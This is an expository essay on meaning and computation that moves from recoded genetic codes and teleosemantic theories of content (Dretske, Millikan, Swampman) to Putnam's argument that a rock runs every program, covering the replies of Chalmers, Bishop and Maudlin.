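Other tables exist in nature. *Virus-host co-evolution under a modified nuclear genetic code* reports that modified codes have evolved at least 34 times. Crick had expected the code to be almost impossible to change, because any change would put mistakes into a great many proteins at once. Actu Alt Plus' *Code génétique universel* (2026) describes a single-celled organism from Oxford in which two of the usual stop codons correspond to amino acids, TAA to lysine and TAG to glutamic acid.

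In the standard table, though, similar codons tend to go with similar amino acids. One theory is that natural selection favoured this arrangement because it limits the harm mutations do. *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes* (Miyachi and Ichihashi, 2026) tested the theory with artificial codes in the laboratory. Mutations did about as much harm under those codes as under the standard one, so the results did not support the theory. Even if the theory is right, other tables were chemically possible, and the theory explains why selection favoured this one.

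### Rewriting the code

In 2025, two groups reported strains of *E. coli* with heavily altered codes. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*, Jason Chin's group built Syn57, a strain whose genome of about four million bases uses only 57 of the 64 codons. The researchers replaced four of the six codons for serine, two of the four for alanine and one of the three stop codons with synonyms, which took more than 101,000 substitutions. Of the remaining codons, 55 correspond to amino acids and two are stops. Because the substitutes are synonyms, Syn57 can make the same proteins as its ancestor from a different DNA sequence.

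The other strain, Ochre, has only one stop codon. Grome, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering a genomically recoded organism with one stop codon*, started from bacteria in which TAA had already replaced every TAG. They removed 1,195 of the 1,216 TGA codons, mostly by changing them to TAA and otherwise by deleting nonessential genes. Three of the remaining 21 were in the middle of genes, where TGA adds a rare amino acid, selenocysteine, instead of ending the chain. So even in ordinary *E. coli*, a codon's effect can depend on the sequence around it.

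Because the cell's machinery still responded to TGA after the codons were removed, Grome and colleagues altered a release factor and the tRNA for tryptophan so that both mostly stopped responding to it. TAA was then the only stop codon, and the researchers could use TAG and TGA for two amino acids outside the usual 20. The cells added both amino acids to a single protein with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

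Syn57 shows that different sequences can give the same protein. Zürcher and colleagues studied the converse, in which different decoders read the same sequence. They used an older strain that has no TCG, TCA or TAG codons in its genes and lacks the tRNAs and release factor that read them. When an ordinary virus infects it, the ribosome stalls at the first TCG in a viral gene and the virus cannot reproduce. But some viruses carry their own gene for a serine tRNA, so the cell adds serine at TCG and the virus multiplies.

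The researchers also gave some cells a new tRNA that adds a different amino acid, such as leucine, at TCG. When a virus with its own serine tRNA infects these cells, the two tRNAs compete. Some copies of a viral protein get leucine where others get serine, and many of the copies do not work. Zürcher and colleagues found ten usable reassignments for TCG and six for TCA, giving 60 possible codes. Cells whose own genes did not depend on the new code could lose both the code and their resistance after repeated transfers to fresh medium. When the researchers wrote an essential gene in the new code, the resistance lasted.

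TCG thus adds serine in one cell, leucine in another and nothing in a third, so the sequence alone does not determine which amino acid it stands for. A physical decoder determines that, and no mind is needed. It is less clear why the viral protein containing leucine counts as *wrong*. Every molecule in the recoded cell behaves as it normally does there. The protein is wrong only by comparison with the one the gene produces in the virus's usual hosts, and a theory of error has to explain why that comparison matters.

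### Triggers or a message

Hofstadter described two ways of thinking about DNA. On one view, so much of what builds an organism lies outside the DNA that the molecule is only a complicated set of triggers, like the buttons on a jukebox. On the other, DNA has "such a compelling inner logic" that an intelligent being who found it could work out its message without a cell.

Korthof (2026), in *Douglas Hofstadter argued against the DNA-centric view*, points out a complication that Hofstadter noticed later in the book. DNA contains the genes for the tRNAs, so in a sense it includes its own key. But a cell can use its genes only if it already has decoding machinery, which it inherits from its parent cell.

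An alien chemist might be able to use this loop to test candidate tables. Under the right table, the synthetase genes yield enzymes that would enforce that same table, and very few wrong tables would pass this test. But the chemist would first have to guess that the sequence related to amino acids, and then predict from physics how each chain would fold and what it would bind. The chemist would still need the cell's chemistry and would have to supply it. The result would be a list of proteins, which is still far from an organism. Hofstadter compared cracking the genetic code to learning the sounds of a foreign alphabet without learning any of the language's words or grammar.

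The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed much the same limit in 2000. He argued that genes code only for the order of amino acids in proteins. A gene can affect eye colour, but it does not code for it, because no table pairs codons with colours. On this view, whatever happens after the amino acid chain leaves the ribosome is ordinary cause and effect.

Other philosophers object to giving genes any special status as carriers of information. Susan Oyama argued in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) that an organism's form is not present in advance in its genes or anywhere else, and Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray developed the point in the 1990s. In Shannon's sense, one thing carries information about another whenever the two vary together. Alligator eggs kept at 30 °C hatch as females and those kept at 33 °C hatch mostly as males, so temperature carries information about their sex in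 the same sense that genes carry information about eye colour in people. The *parity objection* holds that any sense of "information" that applies to genes applies equally to other causes of development.

The narrow reading avoids most of this objection, since temperature has no codons, but splicing raises another. In animals and plants, cells cut pieces out of the messenger RNA and join up the rest before the ribosome uses it. One fruit-fly gene, *Dscam*, can produce 38,016 different proteins this way, and other molecules in the cell help determine which. Griffiths and Karola Stotz concluded that a protein's sequence does not come from the gene alone. A defender of the narrow reading can accept this and still say that each remaining codon corresponds to an amino acid through the table.

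In 2000, the biologist John Maynard Smith defended the broader claim that genes carry information about traits, on the grounds that natural selection had shaped genes to produce those traits. Critics replied that this argument does not single out genes, because selection has also shaped other things that parents pass on, such as the bacteria that aphids need to survive and transmit to their eggs. But the appeal to selection offers an explanation of error, and several philosophers have based general theories of meaning on selection.

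### A user in place of an interpreter

Fred Dretske started from information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. The signal must make certain something that was not certain before. Information in this sense resembles Grice's natural meaning and, like it, cannot be false.

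Dretske therefore needed something more to explain error. He first proposed that a mental state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that it occurs only in the presence of *F*. If it later occurs without *F*, it is false. Jerry Fodor objected that if something other than *F* could have caused the state during training, the probability of *F* given the state was never 1. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske appealed to function instead. If learning puts an internal state in control of some movement because the state indicates *F*, the state acquires the *function* of indicating *F*. It can then fail at that function, as a fuel gauge can.

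In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan began with whatever uses the sign, which she called its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive because a predator was sometimes nearby, so the slap means danger. In general, a sign's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the cases that explain why selection kept that response. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as diving at the true ones helped survival enough for selection to keep the response. On Dretske's definition, a slap that is usually a false alarm carries no information about danger.

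Both theories allow error without an interpreter, as one of Dretske's examples shows. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that follow it north also swim down, away from surface water with too much oxygen for them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the same mechanism takes them up towards the surface and may kill them. For Millikan, the magnet's direction is then false, because following it helped past bacteria only when it led to water with little oxygen.

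Millikan's theory also explains why leucine is wrong in the viral protein. Selection kept that viral gene because its hosts added serine at TCG. The recoded bacteria's own genes are a harder case, since engineers, not selection, chose the new code. Millikan allows functions to come from a designer's intentions, which brings an agent back into the account. But once the cells depend on the new code, selection starts to maintain it, because cells that lose it die.

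### The frog and the fly

The bacteria's magnet might represent the direction of magnetic north or the direction of water with little oxygen, and only the first reading makes it correct in the southern hemisphere. The signal in a frog's brain that makes it snap at a fly is ambiguous in the same way. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, including pellets that an experimenter throws past them, so the signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, these were nearly always the same objects. Fodor argued that we therefore cannot work out from selection which of them the signal represents.

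Millikan thought the frog's signal means food, because snapping at anything else does the frog no good. Karen Neander thought it means a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. If a frog swallows a pellet, Millikan would say it has made a mistake, while Neander would say its eyes and brain have worked properly and it was unlucky. Daniel Dennett thought there was no fact about what the signal means beyond what the frog does and why it evolved to do it.

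Dennett may well be right about frogs, but that would do only limited damage to the theories. Someone could write down a rule under which the frog's signal means Winston Churchill or the price of tea. Selection rules out all such readings and leaves three or four that agree about almost every real case. A theory of human thought has to narrow the readings further, because people can think about flies without thinking about food.

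### A user with no past

If history fixes content, something without a history should have no content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. His body disintegrates and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This *Swampman* walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that it could not mean what he meant by "house", since it had never learned the word. Dretske's and Millikan's theories go further, implying that Swampman at first has no beliefs at all and that its heart does not even have the function of pumping blood.

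Many philosophers find this absurd, because the best way to predict what Swampman will do is to treat him as having Davidson's beliefs. Dretske defended the conclusion with a similar story about a car. Lightning in a junkyard assembles a copy of his Toyota, and a part that looks like its fuel gauge does not move when the tank empties. Dretske saw no basis for calling the part broken, because nothing had given it the function of measuring fuel. David Papineau argued that an imaginary case does not refute theories like Millikan's, because they are about what beliefs are in the actual world, as chemistry is about what water is.

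The swamp thought experiment is easier to judge with a bacterium than with a philosopher. A chance duplicate of *E. coli* would add serine at TCG as reliably as the original, so the pairing of codons with amino acids does not depend on the cell's history. According to Dretske and Millikan, however, the duplicate would have no standard of correctness. If one of its synthetases attached the wrong amino acid to a tRNA and the cell died, nothing would have gone wrong on their view. That seems hard to accept, and some philosophers of biology hold instead that a part's function is what it now contributes to keeping the organism going.

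### Scrambling the correlations

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, made a similar idea measurable. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. One can test for this by breaking the correlations between the system and its environment and seeing how much worse the system does.

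If birds that remember where they hid food were swapped at random among different forests, many would starve within a year, so the correlation between their memories and their own forest has high value for them. Rocks swapped among fields would crumble no faster, so their correlations with their fields have little value. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but it would do equally well over any other stretch of warm ocean, so its correlations with its particular surroundings also have little value.

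The formal version needs a *viability function*, a number for how well the system is keeping itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over its possible states. The reason is that living things occupy a tiny fraction of the states open to their atoms. By one estimate, the atoms of an *E. coli* cell have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as there are arrangements that make a living cell. The value of the information is

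Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled),

with both viabilities measured after a chosen time. This shows how much the information matters but not how much of it is semantic. To find that, one scrambles as many of the correlations as possible without lowering viability, and counts the bits that remain.

In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. It moves towards the place where it takes the food to be, and eats if it comes within one place of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it dies. When the researchers scramble all of this information, the agent heads for a random place. This makes no difference if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, because the agent starts within one place of it. If the food is at 1, the agent misses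 it when heading for 3, 4 or 5, and if the food is at 5, the agent misses it when heading for 1, 2 or 3. It therefore misses the food in 6 of the 25 equally likely combinations. The loss of viability is about 22.1 bits.

The agent does not need all of its 2.32 bits. It can confuse places 2, 3 and 4 without harm, so it only needs to distinguish three cases, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The semantic information is

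2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits,

or about 60 per cent of the total. The rest is accurate but makes no difference to whether the agent survives.

In 2023, Damian Sowinski and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated forager that finds food with a noisy sensor. Adding noise hardly affected how long the forager lived until the noise reached a critical level, beyond which its lifetime fell sharply. They called this level the semantic threshold.

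The measure does not depend on history, so Swampman's information would count as meaningful as soon as he used it to find food. But the measure gives a weaker account of error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when information has negative value for it, as when a mutant bacterium senses the direction of food and swims the other way. Yet that bacterium senses the direction correctly and responds badly, which is different from sensing it incorrectly. Survival can also be the wrong standard. A Pacific salmon finds its home stream by smell, spawns there and dies. Over the salmon's own lifetime, the information in the smell may have negative value, although the fish seems to use it very successfully.

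Measuring the viability of the lineage instead of the fish could fix the salmon case, but then the result depends on the researcher's choice. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist sets the viability function from outside. They reply that, unlike an ordinary goal, a viability function applies to any physical system, and that almost any other goal requires the system to exist. They add that it may be possible to derive the function from the system's own dynamics. The scientist also chooses the timescale, the boundary between system and environment, and the range of starting conditions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices to maximise either the amount or the value of semantic information, but leave open which one.

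These choices can make a large difference, for example when a cell's genes are treated as the system and its decoder as the environment. In a mixed culture of ordinary and recoded bacteria, each cell's genes match its own decoder. Swapping the decoders at random would kill many cells, so the match has a high value. In a culture of ordinary *E. coli* alone, every decoder is the same, so swapping them changes nothing. By this measure, there is then no semantic information between genes and decoder, although each cell depends on its decoder just as much as in the mixed culture. A theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect description length. Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer no such limit for viability functions or starting conditions, but once a researcher has fixed them, whether the cells die does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

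## A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that a computer's circuits do not determine which program it is running. He argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind, because some mapping always pairs the object's states with the program's. A computer's circuits behave differently when it plays chess and when it checks spelling, so it seems that they should determine the program, just as a cell's molecules determine what TCG stands for in that cell.

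### What running a program requires

Putnam's proof concerns *finite-state automata*, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that shows which state follows each one. A simple traffic light follows such a table, going from green to amber to red and back to green. Many automata also take inputs. A turnstile unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when someone pushes through. Putnam began with automata that have no inputs.

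A physical system *implements* an automaton when it really carries out the table. The simplest theory of implementation is the *simple mapping account*. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) states it roughly as follows. A system implements an automaton if there is a mapping *f* from its physical states to the automaton's states such that, whenever the system is in a state *p*₁ with *f*(*p*₁) = *m*₁, and the table has *m*₁ going to *m*₂, the system goes into a state *p*₂ with *f*(*p*₂) = *m*₂. The account is attractive because mathematicians already understand such mappings, and because it covers many kinds of machine, whatever they are made of. But it doesn't limit what counts as a physical state.

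### Seven minutes with a rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through the proof using Putnam's own example, an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The task is to show that a rock goes through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07.

At each instant the rock is in some *total state*, which includes every physical detail of it. Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven equal intervals and collects the total states that occur in each. The set *s*₁ contains every total state the rock is in from 12:00 until just before 12:01, *s*₂ contains those of the next minute, and so on. He then defines two larger states:

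*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of total states | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Physical state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If *a* maps to A and *b* to B, the rock has followed the table. Its states over the same seven minutes can also be mapped to those of any other automaton without inputs. For example, grouping *s*₁, *s*₄ and *s*₇ as P, *s*₂ and *s*₅ as Q, and *s*₃ and *s*₆ as R gives the sequence PQRPQRP.

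The proof works only if the rock is never in the same total state twice, since otherwise a single total state could belong to both *a* and *b*. Putnam argued that ordinary objects meet this condition because radiation from natural clocks constantly reaches them. Chalmers accepts this, and adds that even if a few objects did repeat a total state, the result would still be striking for all the others. The proof also assumes that any set of total states counts as a physical state, even if its members have nothing in common, and that only the rock's actual behaviour during the seven minutes matters.

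Chalmers thinks some critics misread Putnam's proof when they complain that *a* and *b* change their meaning from minute to minute. Putnam uses the clock times only to pick out sets of total states, so if the rock's particles returned next year to one of the arrangements in *s*₃, the rock would be in state *a* again.

Putnam's target was functionalism, a theory of mind he had helped found in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of how it relates to a system's inputs, outputs and other inner states. In the computational version of the theory, anything that implements the right automaton has a mind. If rocks implement every automaton, either rocks have minds or this version of functionalism is false.

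A functionalist might answer that a mind needs inputs and outputs, which a rock does not have in the relevant sense. Putnam agreed that the theorem would then not extend to every object, but argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them, whatever goes on inside it. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had hoped to improve on behaviourism by also requiring the right inner organisation.

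### Searle's wall

Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* traces an early version of this idea, before Putnam's, to Ian Hinckfuss. He suggested in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun could count as having the functional organisation of a human being, if one grouped its states suitably. The most quoted version is John Searle's. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he attacked the view that the brain is a digital computer, which he called cognitivism. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program (quoted in Scheutz, *Do Walls Compute After All?*, 1998).

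Searle drew a broader conclusion than Putnam, though he gave no proof. He had long argued that symbols do not acquire meaning just because a machine manipulates them by rules. Now he added that physics does not determine which physical states are symbols. On his view, someone has to assign them that role, so computation is observer-relative, like the value of a coin. Explaining the mind as a computation in the brain would then be a mistake, because the computation would itself depend on someone's mind.

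### An older form of the argument

Newman's 1928 objection to Russell has the same logical form as Putnam's proof. Russell had held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Suppose all we know about three things is that some relation holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third, and between no other pair. A grandmother, her daughter and that daughter's daughter fit this description if the relation is "is the mother of". But a spoon, the Moon and the number nine fit it too, because in logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, including {(spoon, Moon), (Moon, nine)}. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

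In Putnam's proof, the rock's total states really do follow one another in time, according to the laws of physics. Only the grouping of those states into *a* and *b* is arbitrary, but that is enough for the proof.

The usual reply to Newman is that only some properties and relations count. Newman had anticipated this, and thought that to separate important relations from unimportant ones, Russell would have to make importance a basic feature of the world, which seemed to him absurd. In the 1980s David Lewis defended something close to what Newman had rejected. He held that some properties, such as mass and charge, are *natural*, meaning that things which share them really resemble one another, regardless of anyone's interests. The total states in *s*₁ and *s*₃ need not have anything in common that sets them apart from those in *s*₂, so *a* is a very unnatural state.

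This is a good reason to doubt that the rock is computing, but it is hard to turn into a general test. A laptop can store the same document in countless physical arrangements, which may have little in common except how the rest of the machine responds to them. A strict test of naturalness would exclude the laptop, while a looser one would need a threshold for how much unnaturalness to allow. Chalmers thought that whether something has a mind must be an objective matter, and he could find no objective way to draw this line, so he looked for the fault elsewhere in the proof.

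### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues that whether a system implements a program depends on what it would do as well as on what it does. The *counterfactual requirement* is that for every transition from P to Q in the table, if the system were in any state that maps to P, however it got there, it would go into a state that maps to Q. The rock fails this requirement in two ways.

The first concerns the transitions the rock did make. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled and might have passed through total states that belong to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam had tried to show that being in *a* really causes the rock to go into *b* by arguing that a perfect mathematician could calculate the later states from the earlier one. But the mathematician would also need to know everything that reached the rock's surface during the next minute. Chalmers objects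 that the mathematician shouldn't use this information, because the rock's earlier state alone should determine what comes next.

The second failure is that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover transitions that never occurred in the run. Suppose the table also sends C to D and D to E. Nothing in the rock's seven minutes corresponds to C, so there is no fact about what the rock would do from C. Putnam matched the rock to a *trace* of the automaton, a record of one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

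Putnam had earlier dismissed counterfactuals such as "if the rock had not been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*", because judging them means deciding which imaginary situations most resemble the actual one. Chalmers replies that his requirement is only for a regularity that holds in all or most circumstances, as the law of gravity does, so it involves no such judgement.

The philosopher Jack Copeland raised a similar objection to Searle's wall. To construct the mapping, someone would have to record what a real computer does while running WordStar and then label the wall's states to match, so the computer would have done all the computing. According to Scheutz, Copeland proposed that an honest labelling must not depend on such a record and must also correctly describe what the system would have done in other circumstances. Scheutz argued that these two requirements are not enough. He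 treated the changing conditions at an object's surface as its inputs and built up a labelling of its interior one interval at a time.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers himself shows how to get round the counterfactual requirement. Suppose a system contains a *clock*, a part that goes reliably through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a *dial*, a part with many possible settings that stays wherever someone puts it. Take an automaton in which A and B alternate, and so do C and D, but neither pair ever leads to the other. The following mapping works:

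| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

On the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the system alternates between A and B. With the dial at 2, it would have alternated between C and D, as the table requires. The clock is reliable, so a passing cloud would not disrupt either sequence. This does not yet settle what follows the clock's last state, but a clock with an endless series of states would solve that problem. By this method, any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

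Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably pass this test, since they contain a clock in this sense, perhaps in their radioactive decay, and marks on a rock could serve as a dial. So Putnam's theorem still holds with only a small change. Chalmers thinks this is because these automata have almost no structure. Without inputs, an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it enters a loop. A videotape of Chalmers's life might go through a sequence of states corresponding to his own, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have responded differently if events had been different.

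### A record of the inputs

When an automaton has inputs, its next state can depend on which input it receives. For example, an automaton with two states, EVEN and ODD, might change state when it receives a 1 and stay in the same state when it receives a 0. A system driven only by a clock goes into the same next physical state whichever digit arrives, so that state would have to map to both EVEN and ODD. The system with the clock and dial therefore can't implement this automaton.

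Chalmers again finds a way around this by supposing that the system keeps an *input memory*, which goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The memory could be a strip of paper on which the system writes each digit. After the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1, the strip reads 1101, which contains three 1s, so we map it to ODD. If the next digit is 1, the strip will read 11011, which we map to EVEN, and if it is 0, the strip will read 11010, which we map to ODD. The system would therefore make the right transition after any input, although nothing in it counts the 1s and whoever draws up the mapping has to count them.

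The method works for every automaton with the same outputs as the system, provided the system has a dial to cover any states that the automaton cannot reach from its starting state. This excludes rocks and walls, which do not produce the right outputs, but the result is still awkward. One machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. By this definition, the first machine would implement the second if it had a strip of paper and a dial. Similarly, two people who behave alike would implement the same automata as long as each carried a video camera and a dial, even if their brains worked very differently. Putnam's charge that functionalism reduces to behaviourism would still be nearly right.

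Chalmers adds that the same conclusion can be reached another way. A standard theorem shows that every finite-state automaton has a simplest version that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and that automata that behave alike share the same simplest version. If any extra inner structure is only a detail of how a system implements that simplest automaton, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. To avoid this result, a functionalist must describe minds with some other kind of automaton.

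### Separate parts in separate places

Chalmers's final answer is to change what counts as a state. A finite-state automaton's state is a single label with no inner structure. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, each state is a list

[*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ],

and the table specifies how the next value of each entry depends on the current values of the others and on the input. The entries are like the cells of a grid, or the neurons in a brain. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each entry, and it must make the right transitions from every combination of values. An automaton with 100 entries of two values each has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Changing the state of any one region would have to have the right effects on all the others.

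Giving each part its own strip of paper does not meet this condition. Suppose there are three parts, with strips reading *a*, *b* and *c*, and each part adds the new input to its own strip. The first strip then changes independently of the other two, but the table will usually require it to depend on them. For a fake to work, each part has to copy all three strips and the input onto its own. Every strip then at least triples in length at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and by about the 168th step, at one atom per symbol, it would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. With more parts, the fake grows faster.

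The requirement therefore excludes every fake that anyone could build. An enormous fake that meets it is still logically possible, and Chalmers thinks it should not count. He suggests also requiring that each transition result from a uniform mechanism, or that the recorded states be causally relevant to what the system does. He does not work out either condition, and the second is tricky because the prime-testing machine's calculations also make no difference to its output.

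He also considers whether requiring separate regions might be too strict. Computers often move a piece of data from one part of memory to another, so a single entry may have no fixed place. But without any such requirement, any property of the whole system could serve as an entry. One could then define "the third entry is 1" as a long list of total states, and the combinatorial automaton would be as easy to fake as the ordinary kind. Some weaker form of independence might be enough. The account seems to rely again on something like Lewis's naturalness, because a region of space counts as a legitimate part of a system and a gerrymandered list of total states does not.

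The new definition allows for people who are paralysed, blind and deaf. They have almost no input from the world, but their brains still have the right structure, since many things would happen differently if one neuron were in another state. Chalmers thinks the definition also answers Searle's claim that a wall could run WordStar, because the wall's molecules almost certainly lack the program's organisation. Observers have some choice in how they describe a system, because most systems implement several automata at once, but whether a system fits any particular description is an objective question.

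Chalmers would therefore expect a computer running two sufficiently complex programs side by side to have two minds. Shagrir also argues that a single system may implement several complex automata, but he takes this as evidence against the view that implementing an automaton is enough for having a mind. Even a single logic gate can be interpreted in two ways, so ruling out the rock example still leaves a choice of description.

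### Paths not taken

The counterfactual requirement is plausible for computing, since a calculator that would have given the wrong answer to any other sum is hardly adding. It is less obviously right for conscious experience. A toothache happens at a particular time, and it seems strange for it to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, bases his reply to Chalmers on this. He starts with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round to the next of three positions every second unless someone applies a brake. With the brake as input, the wheel's table branches. But if we know that the brake will stay off for seven seconds and the wheel starts at position 1, it will go through the sequence 1231231. Any device that counts up steadily, such as a car's milometer, can match that sequence under a mapping like Putnam's.

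Bishop imagines a robot, R₁, whose program is supposed to make it experience red as it looks at a red square. Its input stays the same, so many branches of the program never run. Bishop deletes these one at a time until a single unbranching sequence is left, and calls the result R₂. If R₁ experiences red and R₂ experiences nothing, at some point deleting instructions that never ran must have dimmed or ended the experience. Bishop finds this incredible, so he concludes that R₂ has the same experience as R₁. Since any open physical system can supply R₂'s sequence of states, he argues that if the robot is conscious, everything is. He takes this to refute functionalism.

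Chalmers objected that R₂, unlike R₁, no longer responds to its input and just runs like clockwork. Bishop replied by imagining that the memory storing R₁'s camera image gets stuck on the red square. R₁ would then stop responding to what is in front of it, but its program would be unchanged and would read the same numbers as before, so its experience should stay the same. This reply is weak because R₁'s program, unlike R₂'s, would still respond if the numbers in its memory changed, just as the paralysed person's brain would respond to stimulation.

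The argument from deletions is better, but it does not extend to the rock. During the run, R₂'s processor does the same physical work as R₁'s, and a rock does not. A functionalist could agree that unused branches make no difference to experience and still insist that the processor's actual activity does. To rule this out, Bishop must also assume that any object has the experience if some mapping gives it the right sequence of states. He supports this assumption with the principle that a program can run on any hardware, but that principle covers only things that actually run the program, and whether the rock does so is the point in dispute.

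### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989) had already made a more careful argument of this sort in *Computation and Consciousness*. He rules out Putnam's kind of trick, in which a rock counts as changing state because it sits on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 and then from 12:01 to 12:02. He looks for the least active machine that could run a program properly, and asks whether it could be conscious.

He asks the reader to consider three claims:

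- Some program is such that any machine running it on a certain input has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing can have that experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
- What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time. Placing an inert object nearby, with no causal influence on the system, cannot create or remove an experience.

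Computationalists about consciousness need the first two, and Maudlin thinks the third fits everything we know about brains. He argues that the three are inconsistent.

Suppose a machine called Klara runs the program. Klara may be made of anything, but its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Someone writes down which troughs Klara visits on the chosen run and what it does at each. Maudlin then rearranges the troughs in the order of the visits. If Klara visits the same trough twice, he uses two troughs joined by pipes.

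A second machine, Olympia, consists at first of an arm that travels along the row, filling or emptying each trough as Klara would have done. The arm makes all the right changes in the right order, but it is hardly computing, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. The second claim therefore implies that Olympia has no toothache.

Maudlin then adds a float at each trough, held by a latch that the arm releases as it passes. A chain runs from the float to a block of wood, which jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara at the stage she would have reached by then. If the water is at an unexpected level, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The arm then stops and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia would now do the right thing whatever the troughs contained. She satisfies the counterfactual requirement and is running the program, so by the first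 claim she has a toothache.

On the chosen run, though, every trough is as expected. No float moves, the chains hang slack and the copies of Klara remain frozen. The physical activity is the same as when the arm travelled alone, so by the third claim her experience should be the same. But the first two claims imply that she has a toothache only when the idle machinery is present.

Maudlin strengthens the argument with two small changes. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen Klara. Nothing touches it during the run, but if the block came out, the gears would jam, so Olympia is no longer running the program. In the other, her chains slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. A computationalist has to say that the toothache stops at that moment, although nothing in the moving parts has changed. Similarly, if two scans of a person's brain showed the same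 neurons firing in exactly the same pattern, but a connection that was not in use had broken between the scans, a computationalist would have to allow that the person was conscious only the first time.

If the three claims are inconsistent, Maudlin's argument rules out that running a program is sufficient for consciousness. A certain computational structure might still be necessary. The argument also leaves open whether silicon chips or water pipes could be conscious if they reproduced the brain's active causal processes. Maudlin grants that Olympia is a less direct problem for computational accounts of intelligence and understanding, which seem to depend more on what a system could do. But he still finds it hard to believe that an untouched piece of metal could make the difference between solving a problem intelligently and solving it stupidly.

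### Replies to Maudlin

The obvious reply is to deny the third claim. A system's dispositions are as much facts about it as its movements are, and perhaps experience depends on both. But a computationalist who says this gives up the principle behind a common computationalist argument, that replacing neurons with chips would preserve the mind because the pattern of activity would stay the same.

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, instead proposes a different theory of implementation, on which computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it and requires no extra idle structure. Similarly, a glass that shatters shows its fragility through what happens in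 the glass, regardless of what else is on the shelf. If Klein is right, the frozen copies of Klara add nothing to what the arm is doing.

One could also say that Olympia never ran the program on that run, because the water in the troughs did not cause any of the arm's movements. This seems the most natural reply, but anyone who gives it concedes a good deal to Maudlin, who concludes that a system's physical activity must directly support the counterfactuals that make up a program. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions does not seem to guarantee this by itself. One could apparently rebuild Olympia in many parts by giving each region its own recording of the run and its own idle backup. Chalmers remarks that Maudlin's argument needs a separate, detailed treatment, which he does not attempt.

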